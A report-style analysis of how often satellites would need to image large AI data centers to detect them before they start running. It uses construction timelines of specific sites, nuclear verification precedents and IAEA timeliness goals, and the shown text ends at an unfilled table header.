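# How often satellites must look to detect large AI computing clusters in time

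## What has to be detected, and what "in time" means

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in very large data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that can need as much electricity as a city. These buildings are hard to hide from above, particularly during construction, and several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on satellite images to reveal data centers that a state has not declared. But a satellite in low orbit sees any one place only briefly, so its users must decide how many days may pass between looks. A site can start operating before anyone reports it if the gap is too long, while a gap much shorter than necessary takes up camera and analyst time on places where nothing has changed.

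### What a large AI data center is

Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of these sites, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart. A cluster is a narrower unit, a set of AI chips networked to work on one task, usually inside one site. Satellite images show the site, but analysts have to infer whether the chips inside form one cluster or several.

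Analysts describe a site's size by its IT power and its computing capacity. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead; Epoch AI estimates its peak value. Computing capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates this by taking the total number of 8-bit operations the site's chips could perform per second and dividing it by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for a single H100.

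Sites rank differently by IT power than by H100e because some chips do more computing per watt than others. In Epoch AI's database, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts (MW), and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power, at 946 MW, but 1,112,000 H100e. The Indiana site therefore uses about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e and the Memphis site about 0.85, so one kilowatt per H100e is a reasonable rough estimate.

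Their power use also makes these sites conspicuous. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, along with rows of backup generators and a substation. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, which often occupy tens to hundreds of football fields.

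Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. They concede that the figure rests on a single open analysis, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it, though four is a small sample. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they think hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out. Still, 10 MW is a sensible lower limit for what counts as "large" in satellite detection.

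Some proposed rules cover clusters far below that limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require monitoring of every set of chips above 16 H100e, about 1/600 of the satellite floor. Taking images more often would not reveal clusters that small, because the buildings housing them would look ordinary in every image.

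### Why a satellite cannot stay

A satellite 500 km up must move at about 7.6 km per second to stay in orbit, and it circles the Earth in roughly 95 minutes. Because the Earth turns beneath it, the satellite next crosses the equator in the same direction about 2,600 km west of its previous crossing. On a good pass, it is above a given site's horizon for about twelve minutes, but it is high enough to take a sharp picture for only a minute or two.

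A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator orbits once a day, so it appears to stay still in the sky. But it is about 70 times farther away than a satellite at 500 km. A telescope that can resolve details as small as 30 cm from 500 km away would resolve only about 20 m from that height, which is too coarse to make out a cooling unit.

For satellites in low orbit, sharper images cover less ground. A camera records a limited number of pixels across its path, so halving the width of ground that each pixel covers also halves the width of the strip it photographs. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) lists WorldView-3, a commercial satellite, as having 31 cm pixels and a strip 13.1 km wide. If such a satellite only looked straight down, it would need around 200 days to photograph the whole equator once, at about 15 daylight crossings a day. In practice, operators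 tilt the satellite toward places that customers have ordered, which cuts the wait for a chosen site to days but leaves most of the planet unphotographed.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images, but less sharp ones. Their pixels are 10 m wide, which is enough to show cleared land and large buildings. Adding satellites shortens the interval between images without reducing sharpness, but it costs more. In 2021, the German publication reported that constellations of small satellites were already photographing the whole planet daily, and it expected the interval to shrink to hours.

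The revisit interval, T, is the time between successive attempts to image the same place. An attempt can fail because cloud blocks an ordinary camera, though radar penetrates most cloud, or because the image is too coarse or too oblique to show the sign in question. An attempt counts as a usable look if the analyst would see and recognize the sign in the image, and p is the probability that this happens. Daily revisits over a cloudy region can therefore provide much less than one usable look a day.

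### Who would look, and for what

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that an agreement would have to detect. One is unauthorized training, such as a run that uses more computation than the agreement allows or has no license. The other is an unauthorized data center, one that exceeds a limit on capacity or networking. The paper sorts ten detection methods by the cooperation each requires. A state can use remote sensing, which includes visible and infrared images from satellites and aircraft, without asking the state it observes. Arms controllers call such methods national technical means. Inspections need the observed state's consent, and methods built into chips need rules for hardware manufacturers.

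Remote sensing is mostly useful for detecting the second violation. From outside, a forbidden training run looks like a permitted one in the same building, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can even tell AI data centers from other data centers. Imagery helps against unauthorized training only by showing where it could happen.

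A state acting alone might want that list simply to know what a rival is building. Parties to a future agreement would also want it for verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether its parties can verify it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as security features in chips, network taps and whistleblower programs. Those methods work best where an inspector or insider already has access, which may not be the case at an undeclared site.

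Export-control agencies have the narrower task of finding out where the chips went. For example, Epoch AI cites reported agreements under which the likely owners of Stargate UAE, a site under construction in the United Arab Emirates, could acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The US State Department already checks the end use of exported defense goods before and after shipment, and Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar program for AI hardware. In such a program, a satellite image could show whether the declared destination has a finished building with the power and cooling to run the chips, though not how many chips are there.

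Another audience is public researchers, who currently publish most of what outsiders know. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many other people lack. Investors and neighbors use such work too. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that satellite analysis by the company SynMax pointed to late completion at many American sites whose owners denied any delay. In Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025 where the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15. A database that is two months late is still useful to this audience, but that delay may be decisive for a government that hopes to stop something.

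### Finding, following, and telling whether it runs

Finding an unknown site means searching a large area without coordinates. The Federation of American Scientists judges ordinary optical imagery poorly suited to doing this from scratch, because the buildings can look generic. Epoch AI mostly starts from news, company announcements and other databases. Its analysts found one group of buildings after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. A search for unknown sites must cover a wide area and be repeated often enough that a new site does not go up between sweeps.

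Following a known site is much easier than finding a new one. The analyst has the coordinates, and the changes are big: clearing, foundations, steel, roof, then cooling equipment and substations. Since a large site takes many months to build, pictures taken weeks apart can still catch each stage. Public records are often sparser. Epoch AI's timeline for Stargate UAE has a 160-day gap, which is tolerable for a public database, between the start of land clearing on June 9, 2025, and the next entry, when two buildings were already partly built.

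Once the building is complete, the outside changes little, and parked cars show only that staff are present. Heat is better evidence. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu claims that its thermal satellites, with a resolution of 3.5 m, can detect when cooling systems switch on, often days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu sells these images, so the claim needs an independent check. Timing is also a different problem here, because a roof stays on for years but operators can start or stop machines within hours. One cold image is therefore weak evidence about the following week. But the large-scale uses of AI chips that concern Baker and colleagues last multiple months, so even monthly thermal images would have more than one chance to detect them.

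The three tasks need different revisit intervals. A half-built hall changes so little from day to day that daily images are mostly redundant, but monthly images of a finished hall can miss its first weeks of operation.

### The condition for "in time"

For Wasil and colleagues, a warning is early if it comes before a nation has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage in AI development. To get from there to a number of days, the time has to be split up. The warning window, W, runs from the first visible sign of a site to the event that the response should prevent. The detection lag, L, runs from that same first sign to the analyst's report. The response time, R, runs from the report to the moment when an action takes effect, and it includes confirming the finding and deciding what to do. The warning comes in time if

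L + R ≤ W

In words, detection lag plus response time must not exceed the warning window. The revisit interval enters through L. In the worst case the sign appears just after a satellite has passed, so a full interval T goes by before the next attempt. Delivery and analysis then take a further time A. If every look is usable, L is at most T + A, and the longest interval that still works is

T = W − R − A

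As a hypothetical example, if the window is 300 days, the response takes 200, and delivery and analysis take 10, then T can be at most 90 days. If cloud may spoil one look, two intervals have to fit into those 90 days, so T falls to 45. If the response takes 280 days instead of 200, only 10 days remain for a single interval. If it takes 290, no time remains, and no satellite schedule can detect the cluster in time.

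The revisit interval is thus what remains after the other quantities are accounted for, and those are harder to estimate than anything about satellites. W depends on which event matters. The arrival of the chips, the start of operation and the end of a first large training run may be months apart, and a government that only needs to prevent the last of these has the longest window. W also depends on what counts as a sign. Cleared land is informative to an analyst who already suspects the site, but to anyone else it could be the start of a warehouse. Without prior suspicion, the first clear sign may be the cooling equipment, which appears late in construction and so shortens the usable window.

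Some data centers give hardly any early sign. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellite imagery is probably powerful for tracking the construction of an underwater site and much weaker once the site is built. It also notes that a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building would leave a minimal construction signature. If the operator converts an existing building, the detection window may not open until new power lines or cooling units appear.

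As for R, Koopmanschap and Barten say that their analysis ends at detection and does not specify a response. Possible responses range from diplomatic protest to sanctions to sabotage, and they would take different amounts of time.

### No standard to start from

No organization appears to have proposed a standard for how often satellites should revisit AI sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance. Their comparison lists the proposals' limits on computation, which differ by factors of a thousand, but no interval between images. Wasil and colleagues' passage on remote sensing covers sharpness, infrared and automated image analysis, also without an interval. Scher and colleagues come closest to a schedule, writing that satellite and aerial surveillance offers "continuous, non-intrusive monitoring" of large sites. A satellite in low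 orbit cannot monitor a site continuously, and the passage does not specify how many days between images would be close enough.

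## How long a cluster takes to build and start running

On open land, the warning window, W, usually starts when the ground is cleared. At the sites with published histories, the first chips started running between about eight months and three and a half years later. A company that moves into an existing building can be even faster, and one that adds chips to a finished hall may not change the outside at all.

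### From bare ground to a roof

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages of construction in this order: site clearing, layout of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, wall cladding, cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment and switches it on. Hardly any sites have enough published images to date every stage.

A 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, is one of the better-documented cases. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed soil and the outline of the site. On April 3, 2025, 171 days after that image, the foundations were still unfinished. The steel frame was nearly complete after 312 days, and the roof was well advanced after 395. Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end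 of the first phase to December 2026, about 26 months after the outline appeared. An earlier image, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards. Counting from those would add 164 days, but Khazna had not yet announced the site, and the yards could have belonged to almost any project.

Tents go up much faster. Meta houses some of its chips in weatherproof fabric buildings, including at Prometheus, its site in New Albany, Ohio. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, clearing for a northern group of five tents began on June 1, 2025. One had a complete roof by October 14, 135 days later, and all five had roofs after 231 days. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) gives only 56 days from clearing to the first structures at an unnamed Meta tent site.

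The order of the stages can vary. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a building at a Chinese site that had all its chillers (large outdoor cooling machines) before it had a roof.

### From a roof to running chips

The remaining steps are harder to date because much of the work happens indoors. In its data on build times, Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI postpones the date until it sees the equipment. For one building at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three months between completion and operation for installing servers. On these assumptions, the chips go in during the last three to five months. A government that wants to act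 before the chips are installed has up to 150 days less than one that only needs to act before they run.

Actual intervals vary more than these defaults suggest. At Horinger, Building 1 looked complete in one image and operational in another taken 107 days later. Building 4 also looked complete in the first image, except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until 442 days after that image. In New Albany, the first northern tent to get a roof was still idle 321 days later because its power plant was not running.

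Power is a common cause of such waits. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell in most US markets, but cites the property company JLL's figure of four years for the average wait for power. This wait lengthens the warning window only if the company starts work on the site before securing power, because otherwise the wait ends before a satellite can see anything.

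An analyst who cannot recognize a data center until its cooling equipment appears has only the last months before it starts running. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, 121 chillers were in place on September 8, 2025, and the first cluster was running by October 19, 41 days later. The same interval was 135 days for Building 1 at New Albany and 225 days for four tents farther south on that site, though the count for the tents starts from an image that showed partly installed equipment. The equipment may have arrived before the first image in each pair, and the chips may have started before the second, so the true intervals could be longer or shorter. They are still far shorter than the intervals measured from when the land was cleared.

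### What the published construction times count

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction until a site has one gigawatt of total facility power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported this range as "construction-to-operation" times. Large sites come online in stages, so the first chips can be running long before a site reaches one gigawatt. Using the range as the warning time before a cluster starts running would overstate the time available.

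The database covered 13 large US sites when this range was published. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first clearing or building work visible in satellite images, or from local permits. It dates first operation from official documents, or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment. It dates the gigawatt mark from the earliest date when the evidence shows the site at or above that level. The start dates are also approximate, because sharp images are sporadic and coarser ones are available about every three days if the weather allows.

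The gigawatt dates were also forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) expected the first sites to reach a gigawatt early the next year. xAI, Elon Musk's company, projected 12 months for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows 490 MW of IT power on April 6, 2026, and 946 MW on June 15. Cooling and other overhead add about 30%, so the site passed a gigawatt of facility power between those dates, 13 to 15.5 months after clearing began. Prometheus, which was supposed to reach a gigawatt in May 2026, missed its forecast by more. At the end of August it had 471 MW of IT power, or roughly 610 MW in total. Because both sites were slower than forecast, the published range probably understates construction time somewhat.

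The database has since grown to 99 sites, and Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, the most of any known AI data center. According to Epoch AI's overview page, *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Other published durations are measured from earlier or later starting points. The Federation of American Scientists cites 18 to 30 months for most data centers "from concept to commissioning", which includes planning that satellites can't observe. SynMax measures from the first structure to the online date, which leaves out site clearing. It has the largest sample, 138 US projects due online in 2025, which it monitored weekly by satellite. The median project came online five months sooner than older baselines implied, and large campuses were no slower than small ones.

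SynMax, which sells this kind of tracking, publishes the change in the median but not the median itself. It also leaves out the fastest tent projects and the most extreme delays. That is reasonable for planning investments, but a monitor is most likely to miss the fast projects. A monitor who still relied on the older build times would overestimate W by about 150 days, which is longer than the 90-day revisit interval in the example at the end of the first section.

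### Horinger: 612 days to the first building

Huawei's Horinger site, in Hohhot, has a record that starts with bare land and includes dated images of the first building. Clearing began on October 8, 2023, and Building 1 was structurally complete by February 24, 2025, 505 days later. Epoch AI judged the building operational from satellite imagery of June 11, 2025, 612 days after clearing began, because some of its cooling tower fans appeared to be turning. The chips may have started running before that date, so 612 days is an upper limit for this building.

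At that point the site had 42 MW of IT power and about 19,000 H100e. It reached 170 MW and 81,000 H100e on August 18, 2026, after 1,045 days. An agreement that banned sites above 10 MW would have allowed at most 612 days of warning here, and a 150 MW limit would have allowed more than a year longer. W therefore depends on the limit as well as on the builder's speed.

The evidence from Horinger does not show that later buildings on a campus have much shorter windows, even though they can start on land that is already clear. Earlier buildings there took about two years on average from the start of the shell to running near full capacity, and a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. From these two figures, Epoch AI expects Building 6, which was under construction in August 2026, to start running in February 2028. Later buildings do lack the most conspicuous early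 sign, freshly cleared land, so a search for it will miss them, although someone who already follows the campus will notice a new shell.

### The fast cases

xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus 1, inside a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Musk wrote that the work took 122 days "from start to finish", and Michigan Public (2024) reports that he put the finish at Labor Day weekend. Labor Day fell on September 2 that year, so the count must begin around the start of May 2024. But Musk had already announced on July 22 that training had started, as Digital Trends (2024) reported, which would be roughly day 80.

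The July start may have involved only part of the cluster. Lockwood notes that the site had just 8 MW of power that month. At roughly one kilowatt per H100e, that would run about 8,000 of the planned 100,000 chips, unless on-site generators supplied the rest. A response would have had about 80 days to prevent any training, compared with 122 days to stop the full cluster.

Even these figures probably overstate the time available for detection. Musk did not explain what he counted as the start, and the factory was already standing, so there was no land clearing or steel frame to see. The first new cooling or power equipment outside may have appeared weeks into the project. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* also attributes the speed to using existing industrial buildings, and finds that power now lags behind the chips.

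Colossus 2 allowed more time for detection. Clearing began beside an existing building on February 28, 2025, and Epoch AI concludes that the first cluster, about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, was online by October 19, at most 233 days later. At 278,000 H100e, the cluster was nearly 15 times as large as the one in the first Horinger building but took well under half as long. This is consistent with SynMax's finding that size no longer predicts construction time, although two sites are weak evidence on their own.

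SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, claims a much shorter time of 91 days for the first cluster of Colossus 2, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, a newsletter on the company's prospectus. The prospectus compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW site on empty land. If the cluster came online around the time of the October image, the 91 days began around July 20, when clearing had already been visible for almost five months. The name adds some uncertainty, since SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) applies "Colossus II" to data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. In any case, W has to be measured from the first visible change, while a company has reason to count from whichever date makes it look fastest.

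Announcements about the same site can come too early as well as too late. When Musk declared that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, a satellite image showed about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

The northern tents at New Albany appeared finished on August 31, 2026, 456 days after clearing began, but had no power. Epoch AI expects the first six to start running by November 30, after 547 days, only about two months less than Horinger's first building took. The fabric walls saved construction time, but the starting date now depends on the gas turbines. Farther south on the site, four of six tents were running at the end of August, when about 69% of the adjacent power plant's capacity was in use.

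A faster tent site may exist. SynMax says an unnamed Meta project came online fastest in the 2025 sample, but it gives no date, so the project can't be used to estimate W. SynMax also claims that Meta began installing chips in tents in the spring of 2025, though its timeline for the project shows no structures before June 22.

### Chips added inside a finished hall

All of these windows depend on outdoor construction. If a hall already has enough power and cooling, a company can truck in chips and install them without changing anything a satellite can see. The hall may previously have been partly empty or held ordinary servers. For example, Globaia, which republishes data on AI sites, lists an xAI cluster in a building of the data center company QTS in Atlanta, with 11,000 H100 chips and 1,448 older A100s as of February 2025. This cluster is slightly above the minimum size that satellites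 can reliably detect, but an image would show at most a QTS data center, not that xAI's chips had arrived.

Sometimes even the cooling equipment is not visible. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's analysts expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

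Replacing old chips raises a similar problem. The Indiana site uses 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, while Colossus 2 uses 0.85. An owner who moved from the first figure to the second could get about 50% more computing from the same power and cooling. If an agreement set its limit in H100e, a permitted site could exceed it without any construction.

The company still needs time to obtain the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying $30 million to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year, while building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. Satellites can't detect orders or delivery contracts, so a warning would have to come from sales records, customs data or people at the companies involved.

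This gap has a limit, because once a company has used up a hall's spare capacity, adding chips requires more electricity and more cooling. Colossus 1 grew to 200,000 chips, and the Federation of American Scientists traced the associated request for another 150 MW to a new substation visible in imagery. Satellites are therefore more likely to miss chips added within a hall's existing capacity than a doubling of a large site.

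### Slow, typical and fast windows

The slow case in the table is also at New Albany, where Epoch AI dates the clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 to April 14, 2022. Its analysts judged from Building 1's appearance that it was operational on October 14, 2025, 1,279 days later. Building 1 was still under construction on June 1 of that year, so it took at least 1,144 days. Building 2 took longer, at most 1,375 days. It had construction work around it on October 14 and was operational by January 18, 2026. The table uses Building 1 because the window closes when the first chips start running. Horinger's 612 days, or about 20 months, is a better typical value because it falls within the 18 to 30 months that the Federation of American Scientists cites and is close to the benchmark in SpaceX's prospectus.

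These histories favor builders who work openly, because the search for sites starts from news and announcements. Most of the sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A builder who wanted to stay hidden might work more slowly, for instance because they avoided the usual contractors, but would also try to remove or delay the first visible sign. That could easily shorten the warning time by more than the slower work lengthens it, as Colossus 1 shows even without any attempt at secrecy.

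In the table, "up to" means the chips may have started running before the image or announcement that marks the end of the window. The last column gives the shorter window for an analyst who recognizes the site only by its cooling equipment.

| Pace | Case | First sign from above | End of the window | Days from first sign | Days from cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | New Albany, Building 1 | Clearing, April 14, 2022 | Operational by October 14, 2025 | Up to 1,279 | About 135 |
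| Typical | Horinger, Building 1 | Clearing, October 8, 2023 | Operational by June 11, 2025 | Up to 612 | About 107 |
| Typical, land already clear | Earlier Horinger buildings | Start of the shell | Running near full capacity | About 730 on average | No average published |
| Typical, tents | New Albany, northern tents | Clearing, June 1, 2025 | Expected start by November 30, 2026 | About 547 | Not dated |
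| Fast | Colossus 2 | Clearing, February 28, 2025 | First cluster online by October 19, 2025 | Up to 233 | About 41 |
| Fast, existing building | Colossus 1 | New outdoor equipment, date unknown | Cluster online around September 2, 2024 | Probably under 122 | Unknown |
| No warning | Chips added within a hall's spare capacity | None | Chips start running | 0 | 0 |

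## How much delay a response can tolerate

Colossus 2 went from cleared land to a running cluster in at most 233 days. A government that needed 200 days to respond to such a site would have to find and report it within about a month of the first clearing. If the government needed only 20 days to respond, it could take seven months to find and report the site. The response time, R, therefore matters as much as the speed of construction. Past response times have ranged from under two weeks to more than four years.

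During R, the government first confirms the report, perhaps with a sharper image, a different sensor or a human source. Then it has to work out who is responsible. The state that controls the land is usually obvious, but the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the customer who rents them may be different companies in different countries. Finally, the government decides what to do and does it. Governments can shorten the decision by settling in advance what they would do about, say, an undeclared 100 MW site. Confirmation is harder to speed up because it may have to wait for another usable look, so part of R also depends on the revisit interval.

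### Diplomatic challenge

The Cuban missile crisis shows how fast diplomacy can work on photographic evidence. An American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites on October 14, 1962, and analysts identified them the next day. The US naval blockade took effect on October 24, 9 days after the identification, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on October 28, 13 days after it. But both governments feared that nuclear war could start within days, and the photographs left little doubt about what the sites were for.

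Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is probably closer to what a government would face with a suspicious data center. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant on August 14, 2002. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited it 191 days later, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment on October 21, 2003, 433 days after the revelation. The suspension did not last, and the United Nations Security Council imposed its first sanctions on December 23, 2006, 1,592 days after the revelation. Building 1 at New Albany, the slowest of the construction histories, took less time than that, at most 1,279 days from clearing to operation.

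Diplomacy could move faster than it did over Natanz if states had already agreed on a rule and a penalty, because much of the delay there came from disagreement about what Iran intended and how hard to press it. But a data center has so many lawful uses that a similar disagreement seems likely.

### On-site inspection

An inspection can settle questions that an image leaves open. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that satellite images may be ambiguous, and that other states may suspect that documents from a national intelligence agency are fake. Some arms control treaties therefore allow challenge inspections, which can take place almost anywhere in a state's territory, including at undeclared sites.

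Inspectors have to give little notice. The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, which extends inspectors' rights in states that accept it, requires at least 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. When the IAEA seeks access because of an inconsistency, it normally has to give the state a chance to explain first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can arrive in the country 12 hours after notifying the state, which can then keep them out of the disputed site for up to 108 hours, for a total of five days. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody has tested this timetable in practice.

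Five days would be too short to hide a large cluster. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and weighs about 130 kg, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes in total. But an operator could delete the records of a training run in minutes. Short notice therefore works well for enforcing a limit on how many chips a site may hold, but much less well for enforcing a rule about what they may compute.

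These periods apply only where a treaty already grants access. No such treaty exists for AI, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow gives some idea of how long access to a surprise site takes. Three Western leaders disclosed the plant on September 25, 2009, and IAEA inspectors began work there 31 days later, on October 26. But American officials said they had followed the site for years before the disclosure, so the response took far longer than a month if the count starts from their first internal report.

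### Supply restriction

Governments can also try to stop the chips from reaching the site. The restriction has to take effect before the chips arrive, which shortens the window by up to 150 days under Epoch AI's default assumption.

Export rules can take effect quickly once a government has written them. The US Commerce Department published broad controls on the export of AI chips to China on October 7, 2022, and the last of them took effect two weeks later. Drafting them took longer, but how long is not public. A rough estimate is one to six months from a report to a working restriction. The first version may also have loopholes. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a modified chip that stayed within the limits, and the department took about a year to announce tighter ones.

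Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) claim in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. We can infer little from that duration about how soon a blockade would hurt a particular site. A company that has already stockpiled its chips could still finish its cluster, and would be affected only when it needed replacements or wanted to expand.

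### Sabotage and attack

Sabotage can take effect within hours if the attacker already has access to the target's computers, power supply or staff. Without that access, preparation may take longer than building the data center. The security company Symantec traced the earliest work on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, to 2005. Stuxnet appears to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. A data center may be an easier target than a centrifuge plant with no internet connection, but an undeclared data center could also be kept offline.

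Deciding on a military strike takes longer than carrying it out. Israel obtained photographs taken inside a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in about March 2007 and bombed it on September 6, roughly six months later. The IAEA did not conclude that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor until 2011. Israel could act sooner because it needed to convince only itself and, as far as possible, the United States, whereas an international body has to persuade governments that would prefer not to act.

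### The IAEA's timeliness goals

The IAEA already bases its inspection schedules on how fast a violator could act. It starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts, and they exclude transport and final assembly. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of each kind of material, and it uses these goals to decide how often they visit.

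| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals concern a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb after processing losses, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA can accept longer detection times for states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. In the 2022 edition of its glossary, the agency keeps the conversion times and defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a bomb. It now sets the frequency of its activities in a separate plan for each state.

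Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the goals both too long and too short. A month is longer than the 7 to 10 days that a prepared state needs to shape metal into bomb parts, an estimate he considers realistic because Los Alamos probably made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and the board to the Security Council. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states mean inspections happen less often than the goals require.

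In terms of the condition L + R ≤ W, the IAEA allots the whole warning window to detection and none to the response. This still makes some sense, because the agency's stated aim is to deter states through the risk of early detection. A state that expects exposure and punishment may decide not to begin, even if nobody could stop its first bomb. But a government that hopes to stop a cluster before it runs has to subtract R from W to find how much time it has for detection.

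Much of the reasoning carries over to chips. It makes sense to assume that a violator has the software written and the data ready, and to look more often as a site gets closer to use. Cleared ground is then the equivalent of low-enriched uranium, and a finished hall with chips in it is the equivalent of plutonium metal. The timing is also similar. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study of a small, hastily built plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The plant would take four to six months to build, but would produce its first 10 kg, about two bombs' worth, roughly a week after starting. A large data center also takes many months to build and may then need only days or weeks to do what the treaty forbids.

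The analogy is weaker for setting the periods. The time needed to convert a bomb's worth of metal has hardly changed since 1945, so the IAEA could leave its figures unchanged for decades. A timeliness goal for AI would need regular revision, because the equivalent time for a cluster falls in proportion to the number of chips, and the computation needed for a given ability also falls every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computation needed for a fixed ability would have shrunk more than a hundredfold between the revelation of Natanz and the first sanctions.

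The IAEA can detect missing material by comparing a nuclear plant's contents with the inventory the state has declared, but an undeclared data center has no inventory to check. According to Baker, nuclear safeguards that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Finally, plutonium must be stored somewhere, but the operator of a cluster can quickly copy a trained model to another country, so seizing the chips afterward would not undo the violation.

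### What a cluster computes during a delay

If the response comes after the chips start running, each day of delay adds to the computation already done. The total is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work on the model. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so they take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations. One million H100s take about 3 days at the same utilization.

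These times don't depend much on utilization. Baker and colleagues report that training runs commonly achieve around 50% utilization, which would cut the 29 days to 23. 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve that time. The number of chips matters much more, as the illustration below shows. It assumes 40% utilization and treats each H100e as one H100.

| Cluster | Operations per day | Days to 10^26 | Days to 5 × 10^26 | Days to 3 × 10^27 |
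|---|---|---|---|---|
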